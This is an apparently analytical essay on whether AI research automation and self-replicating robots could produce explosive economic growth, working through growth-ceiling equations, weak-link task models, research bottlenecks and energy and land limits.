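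*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) already provides much of what this test needs. Agents try to reproduce each of 19 successive records, starting from the code for the previous record. In some runs they get hints, such as a description of the improvement. Researchers could instead start the agents from a much earlier record and see which of the later improvements they find.

The results would need careful interpretation, because an improvement may work on the original code even though nobody would have thought of it without an earlier improvement. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of the records, so the models could appear to discover improvements that they are reproducing from that data.

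### What AI companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI already run large numbers of agents on real research, but outsiders know little about how the returns change as the companies add more agents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey about AI's usefulness. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

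METR later published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. But even an accurate measure of acceleration wouldn't show whether there is a limit to how many researchers are useful, because the same speed-up could come from a low λ or from tools that can't absorb any more research.

Counting the total work AI agents do doesn't show whether the pace of research has a ceiling. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human research. But if two agents run the same experiment, they may do twice as much work without learning anything more.

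The speed of progress also can't show whether each improvement is helping to produce the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) points out that more money, chips or human effort can produce rapid progress without a self-amplifying loop. To detect such a loop, researchers would have to measure, over several generations of AI, how much each improvement raises research productivity and how quickly further progress gets harder.

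AI companies could measure the returns to parallel research by picking some projects at random, giving them ten times as many agents and enough chips for their experiments, and recording how much sooner they reached their goals. Repeating this with each new generation of models would show whether companies were learning to use larger groups of agents.

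## Can output grow explosively if technological progress is bounded?

A growth ceiling limits how fast technology can improve, but output can also grow because the economy has more inputs. Factories and machines are easy to multiply, but they need people to run them, and an economy can't add people the same way. If robots could do all the work, including building more robots, an economy could keep adding workers as long as it had the energy and materials. Output might then grow explosively even if technology improved slowly or not at all.

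### Robots that build robots

Let K be the number of robots and A the amount each robot produces in a year, measured in robots. If the economy always puts a share s of its output into new robots, then

dK/dt = sAK

and the number of robots grows at the rate sA. For example, if a robot's yearly output is worth a quarter of a robot and a fifth of output goes into new robots, the number of robots grows at 5% a year, ignoring wear and tear. With fixed technology, A never changes, so growth is exponential.

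Now let technology improve at its ceiling, ḡ. After t years, the number of robots grows at the rate

sA₀e^(ḡt)

where A₀ is the starting value of A. The growth rate itself now rises exponentially, so output grows doubly exponentially. According to *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, this is the fastest output could grow under a growth ceiling, even with full automation. The growth rate rises without limit, but it may rise slowly. Going from 5% to 30% requires a sixfold increase in A, which takes ln 6/ḡ years. That is about 90 years if ḡ is 2%, and about 18 years if ḡ is 10%. Since each robot also produces more every year, total output passes 30% growth a little sooner, after 86 and 14 years.

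A singularity would need a second feedback loop, in which more output also makes technology improve ever faster, as in the innovation network of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. A ceiling on the pace of technological progress breaks that loop, but not the one in which robots produce more robots.

FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from an American think tank, objects that equations of this kind balance on a knife edge. They produce sustained growth only if doubling the number of robots exactly doubles output. Robots can't make land, for example, so each extra robot might add a little less than the one before. Let α be the percentage by which output rises when there are 1% more robots. The equation becomes

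dK/dt = sAK^α

The growth rate of the robot population, g, then changes at a percentage rate of ḡ − (1−α)g, and it settles where the two terms cancel:

g = ḡ/(1−α)

Output eventually grows at the same rate. If markets are competitive, 1−α is the share of income that goes to inputs robots can't make.

| Share of income for inputs robots can't make | Long-run growth if ḡ is 2% | Long-run growth if ḡ is 10% |
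|---|---|---|
| None | rises without limit | rises without limit |
| 5% | 40% | 200% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% |
| One third | 6% | 30% |

FAI is right that a small departure from α = 1 turns doubly exponential growth back into exponential growth, but exponential growth can still be explosive. The departure matters most when technology improves slowly. With a 5% share and ḡ at 2%, growth in the number of robots takes 152 years to reach 30%, instead of 90 years at α = 1. With ḡ at 10%, it takes 19 years instead of 18.

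A growth ceiling also weakens the usual reply to this objection. As FAI recounts, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth can be hyperbolic with an α as low as 0.68, because a larger population of AI researchers improves technology fast enough to offset the diminishing returns. Under a growth ceiling, technology can't improve that fast. With α at 0.68 and ḡ at 2%, output would grow at about 6% a year in the long run.

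### When slow tasks hold output back

The table assumes that scarce inputs receive the same share of income however scarce they become. Their share might rise, because plentiful inputs often substitute poorly for scarce ones. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an essay by Charles Jones, gives computing as an example. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Computers do some tasks almost for free, but economic growth depends on the other tasks.

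In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a growth model around such tasks, which they call weak links. Production requires a fixed set of tasks, and firms assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3, so even an infinite amount of one task can't make up for too little of another.

We can see the effect by making some tasks infinitely productive and leaving everything else alone. If those tasks account for a share c of costs, output is multiplied by

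(1/(1−c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at about a third of the economy, and infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by 19%. That figure is sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

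This calculation also leaves the former cognitive workers idle. If they moved into physical work and doubled the labour available for it, the gain would be about 48% instead of 19%. That is still a modest, one-time gain, even with infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

The full model follows automation over time. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

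Automation also speeds up research in the model, and new ideas lead to more automation. The research equation is the standard one with λ = 1 and β = 3, so it has no growth ceiling and no limit on parallel research. Growth is slow only because some tasks still need people.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines eventually do every task.

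Newer simulations, in the slides for Charles Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), are slightly faster. The gain in the first future rises from 13% to 15%. In the second, growth reaches 13% by 2040, when income is about three times its old trend, and by 2050 income is more than 23 times the trend. (The January draft had put the gain by 2060 at 19%, and commentators still quote that figure.)

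Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. If machines take over every task, the model becomes the robot economy, in which output is proportional to the stock of machines and the machines keep improving. For private business, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we couldn't tell from steady growth over the coming decades which one the economy was on.

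There is also a middle case, in which the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Long-run growth in income per person is then

Φn/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself through automation and new ideas. With n at 1% and Jones and Tonetti's Φ of 0.95 for private business, growth eventually reaches 19% a year. If Φ were 0.97, it would reach 32%, and if Φ were 1 or more, there would be no limit. The estimate isn't precise enough to tell these outcomes apart. The prediction of slow growth in this century is more robust than any prediction about where growth ends up.

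Even that prediction depends on some rough data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines began doing them. By its estimates, machines had taken over 33% of the tasks in private business by 1950 and 81% by 2023. Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". If automation had actually been half as fast, the minimum estimate of the machines' lead in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

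### Research that needs physical experiments

Weak links can also slow down research itself. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a field would progress, for the same budget, if AI became extremely good at research. The answer depends on three things:

- the share of research tasks that AI can do
- how productive AI is at those tasks
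- how strongly the remaining tasks hold back progress.

The third works like the elasticity between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model. Benjamin Jones mostly uses a value equivalent to a σ of 0.5. At that value, there is a simple rule for the extreme case in which AI is infinitely productive. If the tasks that don't improve currently take up a share q of the research budget, progress speeds up by a factor of

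1/q²

About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of these became infinitely productive, labour, which makes up the other two thirds, would limit the speed-up to 2.25 times. But much of the non-labour spending pays for microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which AI wouldn't make infinitely productive. If AI could replace only half of the non-labour spending, the limit would be 1.44 times.

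Automating human tasks makes a much larger difference. If machines did 90% of what human researchers do now and were infinitely productive at everything they did, progress could be 225 times as fast. This figure again assumes that equipment such as microscopes becomes infinitely productive. If half of the non-labour spending stayed as it is, progress could be at most 18 times as fast, and even automating every human task would raise that limit only to 36 times.

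The result differs between fields because some depend more on physical work than others. To develop a cancer drug, researchers have to find a mutation that drives the cancer, work out the structure of the protein involved and find a compound that disrupts it without serious side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made the second step enormously cheaper, but drug development hasn't sped up nearly as much. If physical tests took half the budget (an invented figure) and everything else became infinitely productive, progress would be four times as fast. In pure mathematics, where physical work might take 5% of the budget, it could be 400 times as fast.

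The rule depends on σ, and the evidence that σ is 0.5 is indirect. It comes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields that compared teams with different combinations of people. Nobody knows whether the same number applies when machines become millions of times more productive than any person. Still, computers have already sped up some research tasks that much. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not progressed at anything like that rate.

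Benjamin Jones also describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow steps hold back each field of research and slow fields hold back the economy. A tenfold acceleration in software and mathematics might therefore do little for overall growth if medicine, construction and energy kept improving at their old pace.

Smaller accelerations could still transform people's lives. If productivity grew at 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, it would rise about 50-fold in 150 years, compared with about 15-fold.

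### What still takes time after full automation

One reply is that robots can do the slow tasks too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects human labour to stop being the weak link much sooner. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably be needed for several more decades to rewire old buildings, run kindergartens and comfort patients with dementia. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks growth depends on, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. Bayesian Investor considers past rates of automation a poor guide because earlier machines could each do only a few things, whereas recent AI systems can learn many different tasks.

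The 2030 date is a forecast about robots, and rapid progress on computer tasks is only indirect evidence for it. But the logic is sound. A task that needs people holds back the economy because people are scarce. Once robots can do the task, the economy can build more of them.

Under full automation, slow progress in an essential task still wouldn't stop output from growing exponentially, but it could stop growth from accelerating. For example, an economy might need construction and manufacturing in fixed proportions, with its robots initially spending half their time on each. If only manufacturing improves, the robots can at most double their output, because construction will take as long as before even when manufacturing takes no time at all. If the robot population started out growing at 5% a year, its growth could never exceed 10%. The ceiling on overall technology therefore depends on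 the essential tasks that are hardest to improve.

*Building.* New power stations and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, though Tesla's factory in Shanghai took ten months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which each automated factory can build another in two years. Three quarters of the factories do this while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then rises by 75% every two years, or 32% a year, which is explosive growth without any technological progress.

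The example makes self-replication look easier than it is. A car factory makes cars, and copying it requires steel, machine tools, chips, power and all the industries that supply them. Growth therefore depends on how quickly the whole industrial base can double, and the slowest essential part of it could take much longer to double than a single factory.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that a $100,000 robot working around the clock could replace about five workers earning $50,000 each, and would pay for itself in less than six months. The estimate is reasonable for the first robots, whose work would sell at today's wages. As robots became common, the price of that work would fall, and so would the return on building more of them.

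A clinical trial needs about five years to confirm that a treatment keeps patients alive for five years. Companies could test thousands of treatments at the same time, so the wait would delay the first benefits but wouldn't limit how many treatments arrived afterwards. The wait would limit growth if each generation of treatments depended on trial results from the last. If every generation took five years and at most doubled how well treatments worked, progress couldn't exceed 14% a year.

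Some biological experiments are slow because cells need time to divide and laboratory animals need time to grow. Simulations could replace some of these experiments, but researchers would have to check the simulations against living things. But in ideal conditions, fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, even though each fly has a brain, a digestive system and working limbs. This suggests that physics allows much faster replication than today's factories achieve, though it doesn't show that engineers could soon match it.

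*Regulation.* In 2020, an American advisory committee met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the final trial results were announced, possibly in part because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A few weeks' delay adds little to a year of vaccine development, but it would be most of the total time if everything else took days. Permits could have a larger effect on industry. If they lengthened construction in the factory example from two years to six, growth would fall from 32% a year to about 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to weaken such rules, since a country that waived them could soon have most of the world's industry. This assumes other countries would keep trading with it and let it expand.

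People might also run out of things they want to buy. FAI argues that production ultimately has to serve human consumers, and that a pizzeria that keeps getting more productive will eventually make more pizza than its customers want. People can switch to other products, and owners can invest in projects such as space travel that can use almost any amount of output. Still, the argument is a good reason to distinguish physical production from measured GDP. Farming became vastly more productive in the twentieth century, but it shrank to less than 1% of the American economy because people wanted only so much food. Robots could likewise cause an explosion in manufactured goods while raising measured GDP much less.

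### Three centuries of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect these delays to allow at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They start from the standard research equation, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Research effort has historically grown by about 4% a year, which implies that technology grows by 1.25% a year. A century at that rate makes technology about 3.5 times as good. Fitting that progress into ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold.

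They think AI could easily provide that much. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and there is no software intelligence explosion by the time AI matches human researchers. Research effort still grows fivefold a year from then on, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. With that growth, the equation gives roughly three centuries' worth of progress.

To allow for physical experiments, they suppose that research effort has to grow ten times as much, to 10,000-fold, which is still far less than ten-million-fold. They argue that AI could analyse old data in more depth, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest extremely well. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in particle physics. Averaging is a fair way to count discoveries, but it is less convincing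 for output, where Benjamin Jones's double bottleneck gives the slow fields more weight.

A growth ceiling would contradict a different assumption, that λ stays at 0.75 while research effort grows ten-million-fold. The rest of the argument could still be right. AI could supply all the research effort MacAskill and Moorhouse predict, but most of it would not speed up progress.

How much of their conclusion holds depends on how high the ceiling on the pace of progress is. A century of progress in a decade requires technology to grow by an average of 12.5% a year, and three centuries require about 38%. A 6% ceiling would limit a decade to 48 years' worth of progress, however much research was done, while a 60% ceiling would allow even the three centuries.

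MacAskill and Moorhouse test a milder version of this objection, which they credit to Trammell. They replace the standard equation with one in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort and ideas never get harder to find. Technology growth then starts at 1.5% a year and reaches 19.6% once research effort has grown ten-million-fold. They describe this as close enough to a tenfold acceleration that the case is no longer clear. The result is weaker than this suggests, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade and averages about 10.6% over the ten years. That amounts to about 70 years of progress at the starting rate, and it would be less if ideas got harder to find.

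But a slower technological explosion doesn't rule out an economic one. Even if technological progress can't exceed 6% a year, the growth rate of a robot population could rise from 5% to 30% a year in about three decades.

### How much room there is to grow

All explosive growth must eventually end, but a ceiling on the level of technology would not be enough to end it, because robots that can no longer improve can still build more robots. If technology could become at most ten times as good as it is today, a robot population now growing at 5% a year could eventually grow at 50% a year, and would keep growing at that rate until it ran out of a necessary input.

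Energy is one possible limit. Human energy production equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so using all of it would provide about 10,000 times as much energy. More realistically, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could provide 100 times today's energy. With current designs, the panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times the estimated total of known and undiscovered resources. Miners would have to extract copper from much poorer rock, or engineers would have to find a substitute.

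These limits affect slow and fast technological progress very differently. The table again uses the robot population that starts out growing at 5% a year, assuming that the robots initially use as much energy as the whole world does today and that their energy use rises in proportion to their number.

| | ḡ = 2% | ḡ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Robots grow by 30% a year after | 90 years | 18 years |
| Number of robots by then | 270,000 times the start | 12 times the start |
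| Growth rate when energy use is 100 times today's | 14%, in year 52 | 51%, in year 23 |
| Growth rate when energy use is 10,000 times today's | 23%, in year 77 | 97%, in year 30 |

With technology improving at 2% a year, the robots would need more energy than all the sunlight reaching the Earth before their growth became explosive. With technology improving at 10% a year, growth would be explosive for about five years before energy use reached 100 times today's level, and for about 12 years before it reached 10,000 times. A low ceiling on the pace of technological progress could therefore prevent explosive growth on Earth by delaying it until the economy had reached its energy limit. Better energy efficiency, or a robot economy that started much smaller, would allow more growth before reaching that limit.

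Land is harder to replace, since AI can't create more of it. If land kept a constant 5% share of income, it would only slow growth, as in the first table. If nothing could substitute for land, it would become the last weak link, and output would stop rising once all the available land was in use.

Explosive growth could start much sooner if robots could copy themselves quickly from the beginning. At the factory example's growth rate of 32% a year, production would grow 100-fold in about 16 years and 10,000-fold in 33. Solar farms in space could then capture over a billion times more energy, which would allow about 75 more years of growth at the same rate. Beyond the solar system, expansion couldn't go faster than light, so the volume within reach would grow only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth.
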